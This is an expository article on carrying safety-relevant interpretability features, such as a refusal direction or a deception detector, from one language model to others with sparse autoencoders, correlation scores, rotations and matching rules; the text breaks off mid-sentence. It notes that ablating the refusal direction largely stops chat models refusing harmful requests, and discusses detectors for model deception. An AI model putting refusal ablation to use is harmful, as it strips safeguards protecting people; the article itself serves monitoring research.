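# Matching safety-relevant features across many language models, and how the errors add up

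## What it means to say that two models have the same feature

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside such a network. Some interpretability researchers look for internal signals tied to safety-relevant behaviour, such as one that is strong when a chat model refuses a request or deceives a user, and build detectors that read those signals. A detector normally works only in the model it was built for. Researchers use feature matching to get round this limit. They find the same signal in a second model, then in a third and a fourth, and reuse the detector in each. Every step requires judging that signals in two different networks are the same, and researchers mean at least four different things by "the same".

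### Activations and features

While a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Most of the work on matching concerns the residual stream, the vector that passes from one layer to the next. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for each entry in its vocabulary. Every layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at a given layer as the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added.

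Single coordinates of these vectors, or single neurons, rarely mean much. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction (a fixed combination of all the coordinates), nearly at right angles to the others. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they treat the idea that features are straight directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

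Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and parts of a circuit as things they call features. For matching, it is enough to define a feature broadly as a pattern in a model's internal activity that represents something in the input or the behaviour.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code with one number per feature, and its decoder rebuilds x from the code. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used:

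f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

W, b and c are learned weights and offsets, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most of the code can be exactly zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the code, which favours codes with few active features ("sparse" codes). The full list of features is the SAE's dictionary, and many papers call its entries latents.

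The researcher chooses how long the dictionary is. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, and they took no position on whether models are composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. Matching features across two models therefore means comparing two lists, either of which might have looked quite different under another setting.

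### Probes and the refusal direction

A dictionary feature can serve unmodified as a detector that raises an alarm when fᵢ(x) exceeds a threshold. Researchers with labelled examples can take the more direct route of training a probe, a simple classifier, on activations. A linear probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, and training picks w and b so that the score is high on, say, deceptive answers and low on honest ones.

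An even simpler method is to subtract averages. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model. At every layer, and at each template token after the instruction, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless mean ν from the harmful mean μ to get a candidate vector r = μ − ν. They then used 64 more instructions to choose a candidate that stopped refusals when removed from the activations, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

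In all 13 open chat models studied, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction of this kind was enough to control refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made one model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga. These interventions are the evidence for calling it a "refusal direction", because the averages compare harmful prompts with harmless ones rather than refusals with compliance. But Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which steers refusal need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

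### Why anyone carries a detector from one model to another

Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction separately in each of their 13 models. This is sensible for refusal, which is easy to recognise and takes only a few hundred instructions to extract. Doing the same for deception is much harder. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only be producing a learned response, and one told to play a liar may only be role-playing. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be honest.

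Labels of this kind depend on one model's beliefs and goals, so they may not hold for the next model. Because developers keep releasing new models, a team with a well-tested deception detector has good reason to want to reuse it.

One cannot find a feature in a second model by simply copying its vector from the first. Sometimes the vectors differ in length. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two Google models that Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compare in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, have residual streams of 2,304 and 3,584 numbers. Even when the lengths match, the axes of the residual stream are in theory arbitrary: one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to compensate, and get a model with the same outputs. There is no reason to expect two separate training runs to produce the same rotation. In practice the axes are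 not perfectly arbitrary, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. But that is still no reason to expect coordinate 812 to mean the same thing in two models.

The team needs either a match or a map. A match is a decision that a feature in one model is the same as a feature in another. A map is a learned function, usually linear, that estimates one model's activations from another's. Researchers fit it by running the same text through both models.

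A hypothetical team has four models, A, B, C and D, and a sparse autoencoder for each. It has found a feature in A's dictionary that is active when A deceives, and has labelled examples to support this. It wants to find the deception feature in B, C and D, but has no such examples for them. There may be no single feature to find. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, recent work suggests that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once.

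### Four things that "the same" can mean

If the team finds a candidate in B's dictionary, the easiest check is whether the two features are active on the same inputs. The team runs a large body of text through both models, records the two features' values at every token, and computes the correlation. This is the main measure that Bricken and colleagues used, and it doesn't require the models to share coordinates. It is less reliable for a deception feature because ordinary text may contain very little deception by the model itself. A high correlation could then come almost entirely from other text that activates both features, such as stories about liars.

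Two features can also be the same geometrically, meaning that once the two models' spaces are aligned, the feature in model B has the same position relative to the other features as the feature in model A. Lan and colleagues call features "correlated" if they fire on the same tokens, and "analogous" if they are correlated and their surrounding spaces are also arranged similarly, regardless of how each space is rotated.

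The two usually go together, at least in closely related models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary fitted to several models at once, on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Almost all shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand features out of a million, the alignment was very low or even negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way, though they had not looked into it deeply.

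A good map between two models' whole activation spaces doesn't guarantee that their individual features match. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translation, where B's decoder can rebuild B's activation from A's code for an input, from concept consistency, where both encoders give the input the same code. For autoencoders that rebuild their inputs perfectly, each property would imply the other if every activation had only one possible code. That condition fails in general because SAE dictionaries have more entries than the space has dimensions. Sparsity might still have made the codes unique, but in the paper's experiments neither property reliably produced the other. So the team could have an excellent map from A to B and still find no single feature in B that corresponds to A's deception feature.

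A shared description is the weakest of the four. Automated pipelines label a feature based on the inputs that activate it most, and they may label two features "deception". These labels can miss everything else the features respond to. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relationship between dictionary features and human concepts as an open question. Labels are probably useful for little more than drawing up a shortlist of possible matches.

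Finally, two features can have the same effect on behaviour. If strengthening a feature makes model A deceive, strengthening its partner should make model B deceive. Bricken and colleagues found two features that were active on the same text but seemed to differ in effect. The features came from separately trained one-layer models, and both fired on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights, which measure a feature's direct effect on the score of each possible next token, were negatively correlated.

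On inspection, the conflict mostly went away. Both features strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and they differed in small pushes on tokens that were implausible anyway. When the researchers counted only the push on the token that actually came next, similarity in effect tracked similarity in activity well across the dictionary. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one-layer models. In a deep model, a feature also acts through all the layers above it, which logit weights do not capture.

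Which sense of "same feature" matters depends on how the feature will be used. A team that wants to monitor B for deception needs a feature that is active when B deceives, but its geometry can differ. A team that wants to suppress deception in B needs a feature that, when changed, makes B deceive less.

### Why matches do not automatically chain

Identity is transitive: if A's feature is the same as B's, and B's is the same as C's, then A's is the same as C's. None of the tests above measures identity. Most give a degree of similarity, and researchers have to choose a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive. Suppose three towns lie eight kilometres apart along a straight road, and "near" means within ten kilometres. The middle town is near both of the others, but they are sixteen kilometres apart and so not near each other. Similarly,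 if A's feature correlates with B's and B's with C's, A's may not correlate with C's unless the first two correlations are very high.

So the team can match A to B, B to C and C to D, with every pair above its threshold, and end up with a feature in D that has little to do with the deception feature in A. The problem is worse when the matches use different senses of "same feature". If the team matches A to B by shared description and B to C by shared activity, it can conclude little about whether A and C have the same feature.

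### Do models converge on the same features?

This would matter less if models tended to learn the same features anyway. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to that. It suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different training data and objectives, and even when one is trained on text and another on images. One of its arguments is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models have less room to differ.

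"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures how alike two models are with a neighbour test. For each item in a collection, the test finds the k nearest neighbours in each model's space and counts how many the two lists share. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more like each other, and better language models matched vision models more closely.

Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several standard similarity scores rise with a model's width even when two representations are unrelated. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. When they corrected the scores using shuffled data, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which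 inputs are near each other remained.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving part means much. The original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions with k = 10, so an item's "nearest" neighbours were the closest one per cent of the collection. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This evidence suggests that the two kinds of model share only broad categories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that there is no consensus on what the models would be converging to.

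The dispute is mainly about comparing text models with image models, so it is less worrying for the team with four language models. Koepke and colleagues found that models of the same kind kept far more of their agreement in the larger collections than text and image models did. Six language models from different families also ordered the distances between captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

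But such scores compare whole activation vectors over a set of inputs, so a feature that is rarely active barely affects them. Models A and B could score 0.95 on image captions even if B's dictionary has no entry for deception. Detecting this requires comparing the features themselves. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, in which models share computational patterns but may encode them differently, and strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. They find the strong form less well supported.

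## Scoring and pairing the features of two models

To find A's deception feature in B, the team has to compare individual features. It chooses a layer in each model, runs the same text through both, lines up the tokens, scores every candidate pair, and uses the scores to pick matches. A different choice at any of these steps can lead to a different match.

### Layers and tokens

Models differ in depth, so layer 12 of one may not serve the same function as layer 12 of another. Lan and colleagues therefore compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other. Middle layers were the most similar, while the first layer's similarity scores were never convincingly higher than those from random pairing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which trained shared dictionaries on models from different developers, used a layer near the middle of each model. If the team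 finds no match for a feature at one layer of B, B may still have the feature at another layer, or spread over several.

Tokens are a bigger obstacle, because most scores need two values for the same token, and models from different developers usually split text differently. Lan and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* gives an algorithm for models with different tokenizers. Suppose one model has the single token "1989" and the other has "198" and "9". The algorithm compares "1989" with "198" and, because they differ, extends the shorter side by one token. Both sides are now "1989", so it pairs the activation at "1989" in the first model with the activation at "9" in the second. This assumes that attention has gathered the meaning of the whole stretch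 at its last token.

The algorithm aligned 992 of 1,000 text samples for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for a second pair of models. The failures were mostly in chat transcripts and often involved curly quotation marks or emoji. The algorithm also skips special tokens, including the markers that chat templates put around each turn, which is a more serious problem for safety work. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate refusal directions from the template tokens after the instruction, so a team that studies refusal would probably have to pair those positions by hand.

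### Scores from activity, descriptions and effects

The most common score is the correlation between two features' activations. Write aₜ for the value of A's feature at aligned token t, bₜ for the value of B's feature, and μ and σ for each feature's mean and standard deviation over N tokens:

r = (1/N) Σₜ (aₜ − μₐ)(bₜ − μ_b) / (σₐσ_b)

Two dictionaries of 16,384 features each give 268 million pairs to score, and two of 131,072 give 17 billion. Scoring them is manageable because the codes are sparse, and a token adds to the sum of products aₜbₜ only if both features are active on it.

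With so many candidates, some pairs will score well by luck. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) checked for this while matching single neurons on about 10 million tokens per pair of models. The same search on untrained networks found few matches, and their number did not rise steadily with model size. In trained models, the number of matches grew in proportion to the neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons therefore adds 41 to 62 per cent more matches, so the matched share shrinks as models grow. Dictionary features may behave differently, since researchers choose how many there are.

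A high correlation can also come from the method itself. *SharedSAE* (2026) computes a feature's correlation for all six pairs among four models and reports the median. It warns that if the method selects active features jointly for all the models, those features will be active together by construction, and part of the correlation will reflect that selection.

A cheaper score looks only at the inputs on which each feature is strongest. If T_A and T_B are the top k examples for the two features, the overlap is

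J = |T_A ∩ T_B| / |T_A ∪ T_B|

Two lists of 20 that share 10 examples score 10/30, or 0.33. The team has to store only k examples per feature, and it doesn't need exact token alignment if the examples are whole passages. But the score ignores everything below the top k, and many features depend heavily on a few words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that 30 to 78 per cent of the features it examined, depending on the model, layer and dataset, got more than half of their total activation from their 30 strongest tokens. Two features that respond to the word "lie" could therefore share most of their top examples even if only one of them tracks deception.

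Comparing features by their written descriptions doesn't require aligned tokens. The team either turns the two descriptions into vectors and takes their cosine similarity, or asks a language model whether they mean the same thing. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, asked a language model to answer "same", "maybe" or "different". Writing the descriptions is the expensive step. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus per experiment. Lan and colleagues tried pairing features by meaning alone and got good results on some examples but not on others.

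A sensible description of a feature may also tell the team little about the model, because the feature can respond to a recognisable pattern in the text that the model never learned to use. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality measures and automatic explanations did not distinguish these SAEs from SAEs trained on trained models.

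The last of these scores compares what features do. The team adds α times a feature's direction d to the activation h and records the change in the probability of an output y on prompt x:

Δ(x, y) = log p(y | x, h + αd) − log p(y | x, h)

The test does this in both models and correlates the two sets of changes. If the vocabularies differ, y has to be something both models can produce, such as a refusal. With 100 prompts, testing all 16,384 features takes 1.6 million runs per model for a single value of α, so the test is better suited to a shortlist of features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used it that way, steering only with features whose descriptions suggested a difference in behaviour. A perfect score doesn't prove that two features match, because different features can have the same effect. For example, a feature for "this request is harmful" and a feature for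 "I am about to refuse" might both make refusals more likely.

### Comparing directions, and the rotation problem

The cosine between two features' decoder directions, d and e, is quick to compute and needs no text:

cos(d, e) = d·e / (|d||e|)

Balagansky and colleagues matched features between layers of Gemma 2 by comparing their decoder directions. They used squared distance instead of cosine, after rescaling each direction by its feature's activation threshold because activations grow from layer to layer. Comparing directions is reasonable within one model, where all layers write to the same residual stream, but separately trained models have no common axes. If their spaces differ by a random rotation, the cosine between a feature and its true partner is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions, the same as for two unrelated features. For a model with 512 dimensions,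 that is 0.044.

McCann tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) and in a LessWrong post of 31 May 2026, *Features of SAEs are universal*, using nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. Each copy was trained from a different random seed, and so from different starting weights. McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the activations of the others, measuring explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Averaged over copies, explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the position in the network, and it was negative at every internal layer from the second block onward.

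McCann then fitted a rotation by a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Put the activations of the two copies, centred on zero and in the same token order, into matrices X and Y. The method finds

R = the rotation that minimises ‖YR − X‖

The best-fitting rotation is exactly R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX. After this one rotation, the same SAE reached an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from "no rotation" was 31.99, compared with about 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

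This is good evidence against comparing raw coordinates, but weaker evidence that individual features match. In a much smaller toy model, McCann also tried random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it scored between 0.94 and 0.98. So an SAE can score well on inputs that share only those statistics with real activations. A more direct test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both copies. Before the rotation, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer. Afterwards it was between 0.25 and 0.44. The share of features above 0.5 was then between 15 and 51 per cent, and less than half at most layers.

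One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. Before any rotation, features in different copies had best-partner decoder cosines averaging 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders line up while the encoders do not. But if the spaces differ by a random rotation, the decoders shouldn't line up either, because the best of 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would reach a cosine of only about 0.16. One guess is that the SAEs all started from the same random values and may have stayed close to them, since they were trained on just 65,536 tokens. Whatever the cause, features with raw cosines around 0.9 showed almost no agreement in activity, so a raw cosine that high is poor evidence of a match.

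Even after alignment, the best match among thousands of candidates will have a fairly high cosine by chance, so the score has to be compared with a baseline. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares best-match cosines with those between random dictionaries. In a small model with 128 dimensions, the average best-match cosine was 0.73, only 2.44 times the random level, which implies a random level of about 0.30.

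The decoder direction also captures only what a feature writes to the model, while the encoder determines which inputs activate it. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5. Two features can therefore push the model in the same direction while responding to different inputs, which matters a lot if the team wants a monitor.

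McCann's study covers only small models of identical architecture and leaves open whether its results hold for larger ones. A rotation keeps the number of dimensions the same, so models of different widths need a more general linear map. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so cosines computed after applying it depend partly on how the researcher fitted it.

### Choosing partners from the scores

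Once it has a table of scores, the team needs a rule for picking partners. Here is an invented table for three features in each model:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The simplest rule pairs each feature in A with its highest-scoring match in B. A1 and A2 both pair with B1, A3 pairs with B3, and B2 is left unpaired.

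A one-to-one assignment uses each feature once and maximises the total score. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.95. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave only B2 or B3 for A2, and the best total would then be 1.50. There are six possible assignments for three features and more than 10¹⁸ for twenty, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so matching large dictionaries still takes a long time.

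If A1 is the deception feature, the two rules match it to different features in B. Nearest-partner matching picks B1, which has the higher score. One-to-one assignment picks B2, only because A2 has no good match besides B1. Which rule is right depends on how the two dictionaries divide concepts. If they divide them in the same way, A2's match with B1 is useful evidence about which feature A1 belongs with. But if A's dictionary has separate features for, say, lying about facts and lying about intentions, and B's has a single feature for both, then A1 and A2 both belong with B1 and the one-to-one rule creates an error. This could easily happen if the dictionaries differ in size.

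Dravid and colleagues used a stricter rule, keeping a pair only if each feature is the other's nearest partner. In the table, this keeps A1–B1 and A3–B3 and leaves A2 unmatched. This is probably a better default for a deception detector than forcing a match, because a forced match looks like any other, while an unmatched feature goes to a person for inspection.

All three rules accept A3–B3, although its score is only 0.30. A3 may be an orphan feature, meaning it has no good partner in the other dictionary. Orphans are common. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that even SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 30 per cent of their features in one case. Balagansky and colleagues used one-to-one assignment between layers, and the features in the most distant pairs turned out to have no real counterpart.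 Every rule therefore also needs a minimum score.

### What filtering did to one well-known result

Lan and colleagues' 2024 study is an early and influential example of the whole procedure. They took existing SAEs for several pairs of related models and, in the main comparisons, ran 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text through each pair. They then correlated every feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other and paired each feature with the one that had the highest correlation.

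They then filtered the pairs. They removed features whose five strongest activations included a space, a line break, punctuation or a padding token, and they required paired features to share at least one word among their top five tokens. They also dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and cases where several features were matched to the same partner. Usually about 20 per cent of the pairs remained, but for two Llama models only 7 per cent did.

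Finally, they asked whether the surviving features were arranged similarly in the two models. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds combinations of coordinates in each model that vary together across the paired features, and averages their correlations. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the average was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired features. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, was much lower at 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs.

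The filters account for some of this. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, removing features for full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. For one pair of layers in two Pythia models, removing the many-to-one pairs raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35, but the change was small for most layers, and the score fell for a few.

The filters are reasonably well justified. When the researchers removed features for seven randomly chosen tokens instead, the score stayed at 0.73, so discarding data doesn't raise the score by itself. They also paired features by activity but measured similarity on decoder weights, so the test isn't obviously circular. And when they compared SAEs from a trained model with SAEs from a randomised version of it, the scores stayed very low even after filtering.

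So the study is decent evidence that related models share a subset of features with a similar arrangement, which is roughly its conclusion. The team can't use it to estimate how likely a particular feature is to have a partner. The pairs that remained after filtering score far better than random pairs, but the calculation excludes the other 80 per cent.

The filter could well drop a refusal or deception feature. Lan and colleagues point out that a feature active on an exclamation mark may carry information about the preceding words. In "I am BOB!" it might stand for names, and in "that cat ate!" for food. Chat models may likewise hold information about a whole request at the punctuation or template tokens that follow it, and the filter would remove features that are active there. Requiring a shared word also favours features tied to particular words over features that represent what the model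 is doing.

### Rare features

A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active about 100 times in a million tokens of ordinary text, but only about once in a sample of 10,000. If two features are active only on the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. A feature in A could then correlate perfectly with several features in B, with no way to choose between them from the data. Lan and colleagues got similar overall scores when they increased one sample to 90,000 tokens, but such a feature would still be active only about nine times in that sample.

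A million tokens is better, but not by as much as it sounds. For two equally rare features that are either on or off, the correlation is close to the share of events they have in common. If the true share is 0.5, an estimate from 100 independent events will usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6. But events cluster, because an article about a fraud trial may activate a deception feature dozens of times. If the 100 events come from ten documents, and the two features either agree or disagree throughout each document, the range widens to roughly 0.2 to 0.8. These figures are illustrative, but a minimum score of 0.5 would clearly be unreliable in the second case.

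To remedy this, the team can add text in which the behaviour is common, but the correlation then depends on what they add. If all the new text consists of models playing liars, a role-play feature will correlate with A's deception feature about as well as a real deception feature would. The team therefore also needs similar text without the deception, such as honest role-play, where the role-play feature should be active and a real deception feature should not.

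Some very rare features may not be worth matching. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a cluster of ultra-rare features with almost identical encoder weights, 95 per cent of which were active on one input. The shared encoder direction appeared again with other random seeds, but attempts to interpret it failed. Features like these would correlate highly across dictionaries and be nearly interchangeable.

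Common features cause a different problem when a score adds up contributions from many features, because they can supply most of the total. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, where they matched theorems, table columns and other symbols across databases. They worked with one model at a time, encoding each symbol with that model's SAE and comparing the codes by cosine. Features active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary tokens supplied 56 to 91 per cent of the cosine in correct matches, depending on the task. One feature, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", was active on 99 per cent of tokens and was among the five largest contributors in nearly every match.

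They fixed this by multiplying each feature's value by a weight that rises with its rarity. If feature f is active on n_f of N symbols, its weight is

w_f = max(0, log(N / (1 + n_f)))

The share from common features fell to between 0 and 6 per cent, and matching improved on every task with Gemma-2-9B. The largest gain was in matching theorems between the proof languages Lean 4 and Metamath, where a ranking score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.095 to 0.661. Weighting by rarity was not enough on its own, since a random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than the model's raw activations on every task.

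The correlation between two features doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on those two features, but fitting a map does. Procrustes minimises the total error over all tokens, and a feature active on one token in 10,000 adds almost nothing to that total. The team could therefore fit a rotation from A to B that has a low total error but is badly wrong for the deception feature.

Rarity weighting would help, but it also amplifies mistakes. With 10,000 symbols, a feature active on one of them has a weight of 8.5, and a feature active on 1,000 has a weight of 2.3. The weight enters the cosine twice, once for each code, so if the rarer feature is spuriously active in both codes, it counts about 14 times as much as the more common feature would at the same strength.

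## How often features match when the model is the same

If the team finds good partners in B for only 25 per cent of A's features, the two models may differ, or the two sparse autoencoders may have divided up similar activations in different ways. To tell these apart, the team needs a baseline, the match rate between two autoencoders trained on the same model. Even with identical activations, two training runs can produce different features if they start from different random seeds. If two autoencoders for A share only 30 per cent of their features, a 25 per cent match with B is hardly evidence that the models differ. If they share 90 per cent, most of the shortfall comes from the models or from the method used to align them.

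Two dictionaries for one model need no such alignment, so researchers can compare their feature directions directly by cosine.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. Both SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest values in each code and set the rest to zero. They then matched the features one-to-one twice, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

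The two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features by this rule. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. The scores on Pythia had two peaks, one for close pairs and one for orphans whose assigned partners were largely unrelated. Matching each feature to its nearest partner gave almost the same share, so the one-to-one rule did not cause the low overlap.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly with each added SAE, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero.

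Many orphans had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description of A's deception feature therefore does not guarantee that a second run would find it.

Reusing a seed can hide this problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues used this collection for SAE Match, their method for matching features between layers. SAEs may stay similar just because they started from the same weights, so Paulo and Belrose think the method's good results probably depend on the shared seed.

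### Estimates for individual features

An average match rate doesn't tell the team whether its own deception feature is one of the reliable ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature i in one of them, they computed

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to feature i) / 95

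The average was about 0.75, with 52 per cent of features reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs and 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent partly because the matching rule is looser, since it ignores the encoder and lets several features share a partner.

Other studies report very different numbers, even for the same model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs of 8,192 features on the middle of Pythia-70m at each of three settings of k. The share of features with a match in both other runs was 64.2 per cent at k = 64, 55.7 per cent at k = 128 and 3.4 per cent at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

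Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used the same layer of the same model with dictionaries twice as wide. Fewer than 2 per cent of features met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, and fewer than 10 per cent had a decoder cosine above 0.7. With a small penalty on the size of the weights, about 35 per cent of the surviving features met the strict rule, but at k = 40 only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helped mostly by shrinking the dictionary.

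Training length could explain part of the gap. Among features that matched in both other runs or in neither, Lim and colleagues found that the share matching in both rose from 15 to 76 per cent as training increased from 50 million to 1 billion tokens. The team can't judge whether an SAE has trained long enough for its features to match by how well it rebuilds activations. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruction can look finished while the decoders of two runs are barely more alike than random dictionaries. More training doesn't remove the problem, since about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting.

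Researchers also disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of features were stable in an older type of SAE, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty, compared with 52 per cent in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features. The older type reconstructed activations less well, with an explained variance of 0.83 compared with 0.89. Paulo and Belrose also found the older type more consistent.

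Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M were among the most consistent of seven types, with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features. Many very rare features pulled down the older type's average. The researchers tuned each type for the highest consistency, so their figures are closer to what careful training can achieve than to what a team would find in a downloaded dictionary.

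### Wider dictionaries and the atomic theory

A more optimistic account comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a model builds each representation f(x) from a fixed list of M "atoms", with directions aᵢ and strengths zᵢ(x), and uses at most K of them for any input:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

If the inputs cover enough combinations of atoms, this description is unique in the strong sense that any smaller dictionary that describes f exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs.

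In practice an SAE has room for only m features, fewer than the number of atoms. The theory also predicts which atoms it will find. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common. A well-trained dictionary recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so more atoms pass the test and none drops out. Common features in a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one.

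Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. Of the features in the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 72.6 per cent for Google's Gemini model and 69.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron model had a match in all five larger ones. For Gemini, they also repeated three of the dictionaries with a new seed:

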